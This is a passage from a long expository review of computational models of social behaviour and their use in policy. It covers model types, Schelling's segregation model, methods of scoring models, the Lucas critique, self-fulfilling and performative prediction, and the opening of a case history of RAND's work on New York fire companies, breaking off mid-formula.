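# Computational models of social behaviour: their use in policy and the assumptions that made social predictions fail

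## Kinds of social model and the tests they face

A computational model of social behaviour is a computer program that represents people, households or whole populations and calculates what they would do under stated conditions. Governments and researchers use them to work out who gains from a tax change, prepare for disease outbreaks, and compare policies on farming, land use, schools and the economy. Gilbert, Ahrweiler and colleagues (2018) looked back on their own experience of this modelling in *Computational Modelling of Public Policy*. The practice was by then at least thirty years old, and they thought governments had still not made full use of it.

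Every social model leaves out most of society. The modeller has to decide which people to represent, what they respond to and whom they meet, and a bad choice on any of these can make a prediction wrong even when the data are good and the arithmetic is correct. Much of the dispute over whether social models can guide policy is about which omissions are harmless.

### Five kinds of model

To build a statistical model, a researcher starts with measurements of many people, treats one variable as the outcome, and estimates how strongly each of the others is associated with it. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* gives the example of measuring meat consumption and bowel cancer in a sample and estimating the association between them. Such a model can also predict outcomes for people outside the sample. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability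 of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, predicted American teenagers' school grades from four facts: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education when the child was born, and a measure of how the child was doing at nine. This kind of model does not represent how a mother's education affects her child's grades.

A network model takes a map of who has contact with whom and a rule for how something, such as a disease, a rumour or a habit, passes between them. Ormerod (2017) describes one by the sociologist Duncan Watts. Everybody starts in the same state, the modeller switches a few people, and the rest choose based on what their own contacts have chosen. The output is the number of people who end up switching. Suppose people switch once a third of their contacts have. Someone with three contacts switches after one of them does, while someone with thirty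 waits for ten, so under the same rule switching can stop early in one network and spread through most of another.

An agent-based model is a simulation in which many separate actors follow rules and interact, and the modeller observes the collective result. The inputs are the actors, their rules and a starting arrangement; the outputs are a history for each actor and a pattern for the whole population. Furtado (2023), in *Simulation Modeling as a Policy Tool*, gives the general form, which he takes from Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell:

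$$A_{t+1} = f(A_t, E_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = g(A_t, E_t)$$

Here *A* is the state of all the actors at a given step, *E* is the state of their surroundings, and *f* and *g* are the rules that update both for the next step. The Institute of Medicine's *Considerations and Best Practices in Agent-Based Modeling to Inform Policy* (2015) describes a smallpox model whose actors move between homes, workplaces or schools, and hospitals. The modellers introduced one infected person, let the disease spread, and reran the program under different vaccination policies. Recently, some researchers have used a language model instead of a written rule to generate each actor's next action.

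Microsimulation starts from data on real households. One example is EUROMOD, which covers the 27 countries of the European Union. The European Commission prepares the household survey data, and national experts supply each country's tax and benefit rules every year. If the survey and the rules are from different years, the Commission adjusts the incomes to match. The program then applies the rules to each household. According to *Quality assessment of microsimulation models. The case of EUROMOD*, it calculates each household's disposable income and the taxes and benefits that make it up, so an analyst can see who gains and who loses. The University of Essex, which develops the software jointly with the Commission, classes EUROMOD as static. It computes how a benefit cut changes a family's income this year, but an analyst has to link it to another model to find out whether a parent will then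 work more hours.

A system-dynamics model consists of stocks, such as the number of homes in a city, and flows that fill or drain them, such as building and demolition. It does not represent individuals. Next year's stock equals this year's stock plus inflows minus outflows. The main interest is the feedback between stocks and flows. High rents encourage building, which adds homes and brings rents down, but only after a delay in which builders may have started too many homes. The modeller supplies the starting levels and the equations for the flows, and the model produces a curve for each stock over time. *Beyond collective intelligence*, a paper on how groups adapt, recommends this kind of model for studying feedback loops, alongside agent-based models.

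### Schelling's segregation model

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the most famous agent-based model by hand, and told readers they could repeat it in about ten minutes with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a large sheet of paper. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, points out that Sakoda had published a checkerboard model in the same journal one issue before Schelling's.

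In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) scattered 138 counters at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving 70 squares empty. The counters were of two kinds, which he printed as stars and zeros. A counter's neighbours are the counters on the adjoining squares, of which there are eight in the middle of the board and fewer at the edge. A counter stays if at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square where that condition holds. Each move can leave other counters with too few neighbours of their own kind, so those move in turn, and the process continues until every counter meets the condition.

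At the start, an average of 53% of a zero's neighbours were zeros and 46% of a star's were stars, about what chance would give. Forty-three counters were discontent. Schelling moved them, working outwards from the centre of the board. Once everything had settled, an average of five-sixths of a zero's neighbours were zeros and four-fifths of a star's were stars. The number of counters with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54. When he started again from the same arrangement but worked from the top left corner, the board became even more divided, with two-thirds of the counters touching none of the other kind.

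The counters ended up more segregated than their rule required. An even mix, such as alternating diagonal lines, could satisfy every counter, but counters moving one at a time do not reach one. When a counter moves, the like counters around it lose a like neighbour, which may make some of them move too, and the cluster it joins gains a member, which holds that cluster together. Segregation also rises steeply with the share of like neighbours each counter requires. When that share was about a third, like neighbours ended up outnumbering unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1. When it was one-half, the ratio was above 4 to 1. This pattern does not depend on Schelling's particular rule for moving. Hayes (2013) describes a computer version on a few thousand squares, in which counters with too few like neighbours jump to any vacant square at random. A required share of a quarter or less leaves that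 board looking much as it began, while shares near a half produce large patches of one colour.

Schelling's model shows that a sharply divided map does not prove that residents are sharply prejudiced. In another of his runs, the counters wanted three neighbours of their own kind and did not care about the other kind at all, and the final board was about as divided as before. Strong prejudice would also produce a divided map, so the map alone cannot show how prejudiced residents are. Schelling acknowledged the model's limits. He had left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, allowed that individual choice might rank only third in importance behind them, and warned that his percentages were unlikely to have any numerical counterpart in the real world. *The Schelling Model (2012)*, an entry in an online notebook, calls the model beautiful but says it has "absolutely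 nothing to do with" how racial segregation in America actually came about.

### Seven simplifying assumptions

The counters in Schelling's model respond to one another, which many models don't allow for. But all counters of one kind have the same preferences, and the model leaves out landlords, banks and laws. Modellers of every school make similar simplifications, seven of which bear directly on policy.

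- Fixed behaviour: people act as before when a policy or a published forecast changes, so that a tax rise, say, alters nobody's working hours.
- Stable relationships: the patterns in past data will continue.
- Average person: one typical actor can stand for a varied population.
- Independent choice: people do not influence one another's decisions.
- Even mixing: everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, as if a city were one well-stirred crowd.
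- Stand-in outcome: an easily measured quantity, such as arrests, can take the place of what the policy is meant to change, such as crime.
- Closed system: nothing left out of the model matters.

Each of these seven assumptions can be reasonable, depending on the question. A finance ministry can safely treat behaviour as fixed when costing a benefit rise for next month, but probably not when projecting the cost ten years out. The Institute of Medicine presents agent-based models as appealing because a modeller can drop several of the assumptions at once, by giving the actors different traits, placing them on a real map or network, and letting them adapt. But every trait and rule then needs a number or a reason behind it, and often nobody has one. Furtado notes that officials cannot tell which input is driving the result when a model has too much detail, while a model with too little may leave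 out the mechanism that matters. The assumption of a closed system is the hardest to drop because, as Gilbert and colleagues observe, nobody can seal off a part of society from outside influences.

### What a model is for

*Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) lists sixteen reasons to build a model besides prediction, which people tend to assume is the goal. Five purposes account for most uses of models in policy.

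A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as that unemployment will be 6% next spring. Officials choosing between policies usually need a conditional prediction, which is a claim about what would happen if the government adopted a given policy. An explanation gives a chain of causes that could have produced something already known. Exploration means running a model under many different assumptions to see what range of futures is possible, without claiming that any one of them will happen. Much government modelling is exploratory. Models can also be used in discussions, to get farmers and foresters, or two ministries, to spell out what they each believe.

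Gilbert and colleagues think that forecasts of a specific value at a specific date are rarely possible in social policy, because chance events, accidents of history, feedback and influences from outside the model all alter the outcome. They think a model may still support a claim about the direction of change, or about whether an event will happen at all, and they particularly value a finding that a target cannot be reached under the stated assumptions.

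A model can serve one of the five purposes well and fail at another. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, in Epstein's example, but nobody can use it to predict the day of the next one. It is just as common for a model to predict without explaining. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) discusses attempts to predict how widely a post will spread online. Researchers who watch the post for a while before predicting do much better than those who predict in advance, but by then they are detecting a success already under way. A company can use such a prediction to decide how many servers to rent, but it doesn't help a health department decide what to write.

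Conditional prediction requires a model to have the causes right, which forecasting does not. An analyst can forecast next month's hospital admissions from this month's sales of cough medicine, but banning cough medicine would not reduce admissions. Explanatory models have a different weakness, because their builders have usually adjusted them to reproduce a known history and may have fitted its accidents along with its causes. Even a good fit shows only one way a pattern could have come about, which is why Furtado calls a simulation that reproduces a pattern a candidate explanation.

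A modeller whose forecast fails can always reply that the model was only meant to stimulate debate. This is sometimes true, but it is much more credible if the modeller stated that purpose before the results came in.

Epstein argues that even people who distrust models use them. Anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is using an unwritten model, whose assumptions nobody can inspect. That seems right to me, but a written model can still be worse than an experienced official's hunch, and we can only find out which is better by testing them.

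### How to score a model

Most models contain numbers that nobody has measured directly, such as the chance that one meeting passes on an infection. Calibration means setting those numbers so that the model's output matches known data. Validation means checking the model against evidence that was not used to build it. Furtado warns against using the same data for both. The risk is overfitting, in which a flexible enough model can match the quirks of one data set perfectly but fit the next one very badly.

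The usual safeguard is held-out data, which the modeller never sees and which is used only to score the predictions. In the contest that Salganik and colleagues ran on the lives of American families, the organisers gave entrants the outcomes for half of the families to learn from and withheld the rest. A researcher working alone can imitate this. Hofman and colleagues recommend splitting the data in three: one part to fit the candidate models, one to choose among them, and one to use once, for the final score. A researcher who adjusts the model after each failure on the last part and then tests on it again is fitting the model to it by hand, and the score will be far too high.

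A model's success on held-out data may not carry over to years the data do not cover, which matters a good deal for policy. *A two-dimensional party-position panel from text and expert data* removed a fifth of the expert ratings of political parties before fitting its model, and for one survey the model's estimates of economic left-right position correlated with the missing ratings at 0.974. This score is excellent, but the missing ratings came from the same surveys as the rest, so it is little evidence that the pattern will persist in other years. Predictions for those years still depend on the assumption of stable relationships.

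A model's score also needs to be compared with a baseline, a simple prediction that the model must beat to be worth using. Hofman and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were at their most-visited place 70% of the time. A program that locates people correctly 70% of the time is therefore no better than guessing that they are at their most-visited place.

Salganik and colleagues built the simplest baseline of all, the average, into their measure of accuracy, the holdout R-squared:

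$$R^2_{\text{Holdout}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_{i}(y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{Training}})^2}$$

Both sums run over the held-out cases. In the top sum, *y* is what happened to each person and *ŷ* is the model's prediction, so the sum is the model's total squared error. The bottom sum is the total squared error from guessing the average of the training data (the cases the modeller was allowed to see) for everyone. If guessing the average has a squared error of 1.0 and the model has 0.8, the score is 1 − 0.8/1.0, or 0.2. Perfect prediction scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and a model worse than guessing the average scores below zero. Because the errors are squared, a score of 0.2 means the typical miss shrinks only from 1.0 to about 0.89.

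*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* includes a warning about comparing R-squared between yes-or-no outcomes of different frequency. In the families contest, 21% of the main carers in the training data had lost a job but only 6% of households had been evicted, so guessing the average gives a much smaller squared error for eviction. Equal R-squared scores on the two outcomes therefore need not mean equal skill. Hofman and colleagues used one set of Twitter posts and one model to show that the choice of measure can even reverse the conclusion. A researcher who measured how well the model separated successful posts from unsuccessful ones, on a chosen subset, could correctly report extremely accurate predictions, while another who computed R-squared on all the posts would correctly report that 60% of the variation remained unexplained.

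Salganik and colleagues suggest that officials ask whether a model is accurate enough for its intended use, whether a complex model beats a simple one or an expert, and whether the improvement justifies the effort of building and understanding it. These questions suggest a general standard for social models, which is that a model is useful for policy if it leads to a better decision than the best simple alternative would, whether that is last year's average, a four-variable formula or the judgement of someone who knows the field.

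The standard concerns decisions, so accuracy alone does not determine whether a model meets it. Suppose a model predicts 900 new jobs from one training scheme and 500 from another that costs the same, and the true figures are 600 and 300. Both forecasts are far too high, but a minister who relied on them would still pick the better scheme. A far more accurate model would not have helped if the minister was going to pick that scheme anyway. Researchers cannot observe what officials would have decided without the model, so they mostly have to compare its predictions with a baseline's instead.

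## Theoretical arguments about the limits of social prediction

Several economists and philosophers have argued that even when a model beats its baseline on held-out data, this cannot show what will happen once a government acts on the model. Better data and faster computers would not answer their objections, because people plan ahead, read forecasts and make discoveries, and because quite different habits can produce the same pattern. None of these arguments proves that predicting society is impossible, though they are often cited in debate as if they did, and they do not all apply to the same kind of prediction.

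### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), took aim at the large statistical models that economists were using to compare government policies. He wrote their general form as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is the policy, *ε* stands for random shocks, and *θ* is a set of fixed numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of an extra dollar that households spend. To compare two tax policies, an analyst sets *x* to each one in turn, keeps *θ* the same and runs the equation forward. Lucas objected that *θ* summarises the decisions of households and firms, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy therefore changes *θ* as well as *x*, but the analyst's runs still use the values estimated under the old policy.

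His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose the true relation in some country is

$$u = 6 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where *u* is the unemployment rate, *π* is inflation and *πᵉ* is the inflation that people expect, all in per cent. For decades inflation has bobbed around zero, and zero is what everyone expects. An economist who plots the data will find that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment, and held-out years from the same decades will confirm it. The government therefore aims for 4% inflation, and unemployment duly falls to 6 − 0.5 × 4, or 4%. Then workers and firms come to expect 4%. The bracket shrinks to zero and unemployment goes back to 6%, with inflation still at 4%. Getting unemployment down to 4% again would take 8% inflation, and 12% once people expected 8%.

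The slope of the curve can change too. In Lucas's version, a seller who sees the price of his own goods rise cannot tell whether buyers want more of them or all prices are rising. He produces more only to the extent that he believes buyers want more. If *τ*² is the variance of relative prices and *σ*² the variance of the general price level, he attributes a share *τ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²) of any unexpected price rise to demand for his own goods. That share is a half when the variances are equal and a quarter when the variance of the general price level is three times that of relative prices. If a government makes inflation erratic to exploit the curve, output will therefore respond less to surprise inflation.

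The old models could also underestimate a policy's effect. Another of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Firms have more reason to buy now if they expect the credit to end soon than if they think it is permanent. The standard method treated every credit as permanent. Assuming a cost of capital of 14% a year and machinery that loses 15% of its value each year, Lucas calculated that a credit that was typically off for five years and on for one would have about 4.5 times the effect the standard method predicted. He thought realistic delays would lower the figure somewhat.

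Lucas called the models' short-term forecasting record a success. He explained that forecasters achieved it by largely ignoring data from before 1947, re-estimating their equations often, and shifting a whole equation up or down after a run of errors in one direction. These practices keep next quarter's forecast accurate while the parameters *θ* drift, but they do not help predict what a different policy would do over ten years. The assumptions that fail in that conditional prediction are fixed behaviour and stable relationships.

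How much this matters depends on how far people adapt. Suppose expected inflation settles at some fraction *k* of actual inflation, so that unemployment is 6 − 0.5(1 − *k*)*π*. Inflation of 4% then brings unemployment of 4% if *k* is 0, 5% if it is a half and 6% if it is 1. With *k* at a half, the government permanently gets half the fall in unemployment that the old curve predicted, and might think that worthwhile. Lucas assumed that people forecast as well as their information allows, so *k* equals 1 once they understand the policy. He showed that a model's parameters can change, and he calculated how far they would change for such people. He did not measure how far they had changed after any particular policy, and without a measurement nobody can tell whether an old model is slightly wrong or worthless.

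Lucas gave two reasons not to dismiss his critique on the grounds that people adapt slowly and a minister may care only about the next two years. First, some policies change behaviour at once. When a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households immediately spend a larger share of their remaining income because they know their income will recover. Second, when behaviour changes slowly, the resulting losses still occur and someone should count them.

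Economists can instead build the adaptation into the model. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes a way to do this with existing models. It simulates different steady rates of money growth in two of them, one from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and the other known as FRB-MIT-Penn, with the people in the model forming new expectations under each rate. Lucas favoured work of this kind. He believed that economists could not predict the effects of improvised measures, but could predict those of a stable rule if the government announced it and the public understood it, because everyone would then be reacting to the same thing.

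Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports that the economists Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that this remedy, the approach of Lucas and his ally Thomas Sargent, is open to the same criticism. When a government changes its rule after studying a model, people could have anticipated the change. If they did, their behaviour under the old rule already reflected the chance of a new one. An analyst can add a model of how governments choose rules, but people may anticipate that too. At some point the analyst has to hold something fixed, and the sensible choice is whatever changes least over the period in question.

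### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People react to predictions as well as to policies. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true, and illustrated it with a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals make it insolvent by the end of the next day. In a footnote, he called the opposite case, a prediction that defeats itself, a suicidal prophecy. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, the philosopher Karl Popper called the self-fulfilling kind the "Oedipus effect".

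Merton's main concern was race. White trade unionists kept black workers out of their unions on the grounds that black workers broke strikes. Many black workers, shut out of most other jobs, took the ones offered by employers facing strikes. Merton's evidence that the exclusion came first was that black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from the industries whose unions had since admitted black members. A statistical model fitted to the earlier years would have predicted strikebreaking accurately, and a union that relied on it would have prolonged the strikebreaking. So a forecast's accuracy is weak evidence for the theory behind it when people have been acting on the forecast.

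Self-defeating forecasts raise the opposite problem. Imagine a town where 80% of people would catch flu this winter if nobody took precautions. The health agency publishes a forecast, and the higher it is, the more people take care:

$$\text{outcome} = 0.8 - 0.6 \times \text{forecast}$$

If the agency announces 0.8, the outcome is 0.8 − 0.48, or 0.32. By spring the forecast looks far too high, although announcing it spared nearly half the town. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) likewise warns that disease forecasts can seem wrong in hindsight largely because officials acted on them. The agency could have made an accurate forecast by announcing 0.5, since the outcome would then be 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5.

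The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that no authoritative economic forecast could allow for its own influence. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) replied that it often could, and Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts that year. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof. On a graph of the resulting outcome against the forecast, both running from 0 to 1, a forecast is correct wherever the curve meets the diagonal, where the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge, so if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

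The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but the agency still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole curve, including how far the public will believe the announcement. Trial and error can sometimes replace that knowledge. Suppose the flu agency publishes the previous winter's figure each year, starting with a forecast of 0.8. The first four outcomes are 0.32, 0.61, 0.44 and 0.54, and each winter the gap from 0.5 shrinks to 60% of what it was. If the town reacted more than one for one to changes in the forecast, the gap would grow instead.

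Breaks in the reaction curve are a more serious difficulty, because they can leave no correct forecast. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel's objection that people's reactions are rarely as smooth as the proof requires. Suppose the town's mayor closes schools and theatres whenever the forecast is 0.4 or above, which holds infections to 0.1, but otherwise does nothing, and infections reach 0.8. No forecast would then be correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct version. Both can be right, because whether a correct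 forecast exists depends on how people and officials react in the particular case. It is less likely to exist when officials act on thresholds, as many do.

In some situations, more than one forecast would come true if announced. In Merton's example, a bank will survive if depositors expect it to survive and fail if they expect it to fail, so a trusted forecaster who announces either outcome will be right. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, from people who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a jam. When people follow others, a forecaster whom everyone believes can make a correct public forecast even when unable to make a correct private one. When people do the opposite of others, their learning from mistakes can make a correct public forecast possible even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe it.

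It is therefore useful to know in which direction people react to a prediction, and researchers can test this. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* describes a survey experiment in which people became more willing to vote for a party when they learned that it was gaining in the polls. There was weaker evidence that they moved away from parties that were losing support, and no evidence of sympathy for the underdog. The size of the effect could be quite different in a real election, since people may not vote the way they answer in a survey.

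### Performative prediction

For a long time, machine learning researchers relied on a standard theory that assumes a model's predictions cannot affect the process that produces the data. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, dropped that assumption and let the distribution of the data depend on which model is in use. Most models that a government would pay for make predictions that are performative in this sense. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, calls all predictions about people performative, which goes too far because a forecast that nobody sees has no effect.

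Once the data depend on the model, there are two ways for a model to be the best. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one has produced. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data that the other model would itself produce. Writing *D*(*θ*) for the data that appear after someone deploys model *θ*, the conditions are

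$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_{PS})), \qquad \theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$$

where risk means average error. An organisation can check for stability by collecting fresh data and seeing whether retraining would change the model. Checking for optimality is much harder, because nobody has data from the models that nobody deployed.

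Most organisations deal with changing data by retraining their models, as the flu agency did. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model if the measure of error meets two mathematical conditions and the population's reaction is weak enough, and that the guarantee fails if any of these three conditions does. Even a stable model can be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which, for a certain range of reaction strengths, retraining settles on the model with the largest error.

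Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returned to the question of 1954 with these tools. He proved that by randomising, a forecaster can always make predictions that influence outcomes and still match them on average, even when a small change in the prediction makes the outcome jump. This takes about as much data and computing as ordinary prediction. In the town with the decisive mayor, the agency can randomly announce just under 0.4 three times in seven, when infections will reach 0.8, and exactly 0.4 the other four times, when they will stop at 0.1. The average outcome is (3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.1)/7 = 0.4, in line with the announcements, although infections in any single winter are either 0.8 or 0.1.

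Perdomo acknowledges that this is much less than a minister would want. His predictions can pass every test of whether they match outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation between people. In an extreme case, suppose a school's predictions encourage or discourage students so strongly that each student's chance of passing an exam becomes whatever the school predicts. If the school gives everyone a 50% chance, half will pass. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the students who will pass from those who will fail, and its squared error is the largest a calibrated forecast can have here. Predicting that everyone will pass, or that everyone will fail, would produce no error.

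The last two forecasts are equally accurate, but one is better for the students. Accuracy also fails to identify the better outcome in the flu town, where the correct forecast of 0.5 leaves half the town ill and the incorrect forecast of 0.8 leaves a third ill. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or fitting the world as it is, from steering, or moving it to where the forecaster wants it. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) showed how to build a single predictor that yields the best decision for each of many competing goals, leaving the choice of goal open. If an agency steers by announcing figures it does not believe, people will presumably stop listening. It can do better with a conditional prediction, such as that 80% will fall ill if nobody takes precautions, which is honest and stays true after everyone has heard it.

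The recent theorems keep some of the old assumptions. In Perdomo's 2025 setting, and in the one he studied with Kim, a prediction about one person affects only that person's outcome. This is a form of independent choice and rules out contagion, so the flu example fits only if the whole town is treated as a single case with one public forecast. The reaction to forecasts also has to stay the same while the forecaster learns it. Residents who discovered that their agency was randomising its forecasts would probably stop listening, which would change the reaction.

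When the reaction to a forecast is uncertain, even an honest forecaster may do best to publish a figure that is wrong on average. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) derives this result for forecasts that feed into policy. In the flu town, suppose the coefficient is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.0, rather than known to be 0.6. Announcing 0.5 leads to an outcome of 0.7 or 0.3, with an average squared error of 0.04. Announcing 0.47 lowers that error slightly, to 0.038, although the average outcome is then 0.52. The error falls because the unknown coefficient multiplies a smaller number, so the outcome varies less. An auditor who found that the agency's forecasts were a little low on average might conclude that its model was faulty, even though the agency had allowed for the reaction correctly.

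### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Popper made a more sweeping argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against theories that claim to have found the laws of history. His premises are that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, at least as far as new knowledge shapes it. The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Predicting the content of next year's discovery would mean making the discovery now, and Popper argued that no predictor, human or mechanical, can work out its own future results in advance. A demographer projecting birth rates in 1950, for example, could not have allowed in detail for the contraceptive pill, which reached American patients about ten years later.

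However, a forecaster does not always need to know the content of a future discovery. Someone can expect a vaccine within the decade without knowing how it will work, or extrapolate the falling price of a machine without knowing which improvements will make it cheaper. Such forecasts rely on stable relationships and often fail, but Popper's argument does not rule them out. His first premise, that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, is also a matter of degree. New knowledge will greatly affect how people earn a living in fifty years but will have very little effect on next month's unemployment rate. Popper's argument therefore refutes the assumption that society is a closed system over long periods.

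Popper said the argument still allows social theories to be tested by predicting that certain things will happen under certain conditions. Elsewhere in the book, he contrasts a forecast that a typhoon is coming with an engineer's statement that a shelter must have certain features to withstand one. He thought social science should supply predictions of the second kind, which are conditional.

Lucas accepted short-range forecasts but attacked conditional predictions, which Popper defended. Popper's engineer can rely on the strength of concrete staying the same whatever shelter is planned, but a tax office has to allow for taxpayers who may change their behaviour when they learn of a new tax. Conditional predictions survive both arguments when the new policy resembles past ones that people understood and the period is too short for discoveries to matter much. Many ordinary decisions about benefits,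 school places or bus fares meet these conditions, unlike plans for an economy in 2080.

### Different rules, the same pattern

The arguments so far concern change, but a model can also mislead about the present, because the wrong rules may match today's data perfectly. Epstein argued for agent-based models in *Generative Social Science* (2006) with the slogan "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." A researcher who claims that certain individual habits produce a social pattern should be able to reproduce the pattern by simulating those habits. Many verbal theories would fail this test. But passing it does not show that the rules are correct, and Epstein accepted that rules which pass are still only candidate explanations.

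Models that assume different causes can fit the same data yet predict different effects from the same policy. Suppose a town has ten streets of ten houses, with solar panels on every roof in five streets and on none in the other five. One modeller assumes that a household installs panels once two others in its street have them. Another assumes that only rich households install panels, and that rich and poor live in different streets. Both models reproduce the map exactly. The council is considering giving free panels to two houses in each bare street. If households imitate their neighbours, the rest of each street follows and the town gains fifty roofs with panels. If income determines who installs them, the town gains ten. The council cannot tell from the map alone which prediction is right. Similarly, Schelling's checkerboard model produces a segregated pattern, but a match between that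 pattern and a real city does not establish what causes segregation there.

A model can produce the right result by a different process from the one it is meant to explain. In an example that Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) borrow from the philosopher Carl Craver, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales multiply numbers correctly, but most people do not multiply that way. Their paper, *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, proposes a scale for how much researchers can claim from a simulation. A Level 0 model has no stated pattern to explain, and a Level 1 model reproduces a defined pattern by whatever means. A Level 2 model adds a hypothesis about which parts of the program represent which real causes, and a Level 3 model has evidence for that hypothesis. They put Schelling's model at Level 2 because he did not take his thresholds from data. Their Level 3 example simulates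 a valley where the Anasazi, a farming people of the American Southwest, lived from about 800 to 1350. It reproduces the collapse in population, using harvests reconstructed from tree rings and soils and household sizes taken from studies of Pueblo peoples.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a Level 1 model cannot support claims about an untried policy, since nothing ties its inner workings to real causes. The example of the town with the solar panels supports their argument. Their warning applies especially to simulations run on language models, whose builders often show that each simulated person behaves believably and then treat this as evidence about the society. Level 3 is easy to reach, though, because any relevant evidence is enough, and that evidence may concern the inputs while leaving the main hypothesis open. For example, accurate harvests in the Anasazi model do not establish that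 harvests drove people's decisions.

The scale is also hard to apply consistently. Two members of the team independently scored fifteen papers on language-model simulations, and their agreement was 0.207, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they clarified the instructions and scored claims about individuals separately from claims about the simulated society, agreement reached 0.503 for individuals but only 0.255 for the society. The team turned the scale into a checklist, which is probably its best use.

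Evidence narrows the set of possible mechanisms, but never to just one. A failed test does not show which part of a model is wrong, and a confirmed cause can work in several ways. Zhao and colleagues also cite the philosopher Eckhart Arnold, who argues that the common defence "all models simplify" holds only if researchers can separate the cause in the model from the other causes at work in the real case.

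A council can choose between solar schemes without knowing which mechanism is the true one. It can run both models on each scheme, and if a loan for poor households beats free panels in both models, the dispute between the modellers does not affect the choice. If the models favour different schemes, the council can test for imitation, which should make panels spread along a street after the first two installations. It can check the dates of past installations, or give away two sets of panels on a street that has none and see whether other households install them within a year.

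## Case histories of four influential models, 1960s to 1990s

While economists were working out these objections, governments were acting on social models. Green and Kolesar (2004) recall in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* that in the late 1960s American commentators seriously asked why a country that could land a man on the moon could not solve its social problems. Within a few years New York was using models to choose which fire companies to close, and Jay Forrester and his colleagues at MIT had simulated first a city and then the whole world. Canada later relied on a model of its cod stocks that failed partly because of what it left out about the fishers.

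### New York's fire companies

Fire alarms in New York rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while its firefighting resources hardly grew. Some fire companies, each an engine or ladder truck with its crew, were going out more than 8,000 times a year. In 1968 Mayor John Lindsay brought in the RAND Corporation, a military think tank that wanted civilian work, and the resulting New York City-RAND Institute advised the fire department until 1975. Kolesar was on the team, whose members slept in firehouses, sat beside the dispatchers and spent months cleaning up five years of alarm records. They also built a simulation in which fires broke out and companies responded under whatever rules the analysts chose.

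The simulation soon explained why a new engine company had not relieved an overworked one. In 1967 the department had put Engine 85 in the same Bronx firehouse as Engine 82, expecting to halve Engine 82's load, but a year later they were the two busiest companies in the city. Dispatchers were supposed to send three engines to an alarm, but often fewer were free, so the new engine mostly went as an extra to rubbish fires and false alarms. The remedy was to send fewer companies to alarms that were probably minor. This account comes from Wolfe's *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood* (2011). Wolfe belongs to the family of John O'Hagan, the fire chief at the time, and wrote to defend him, but she is quoting RAND's own 1974 report.

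The city mainly wanted to know how many companies it needed and where to put them. For that the team came to rely on much simpler mathematics, which Kolesar and Blum (1973) set out in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*:

$$D = k\sqrt{\frac{A}{n-b}}$$

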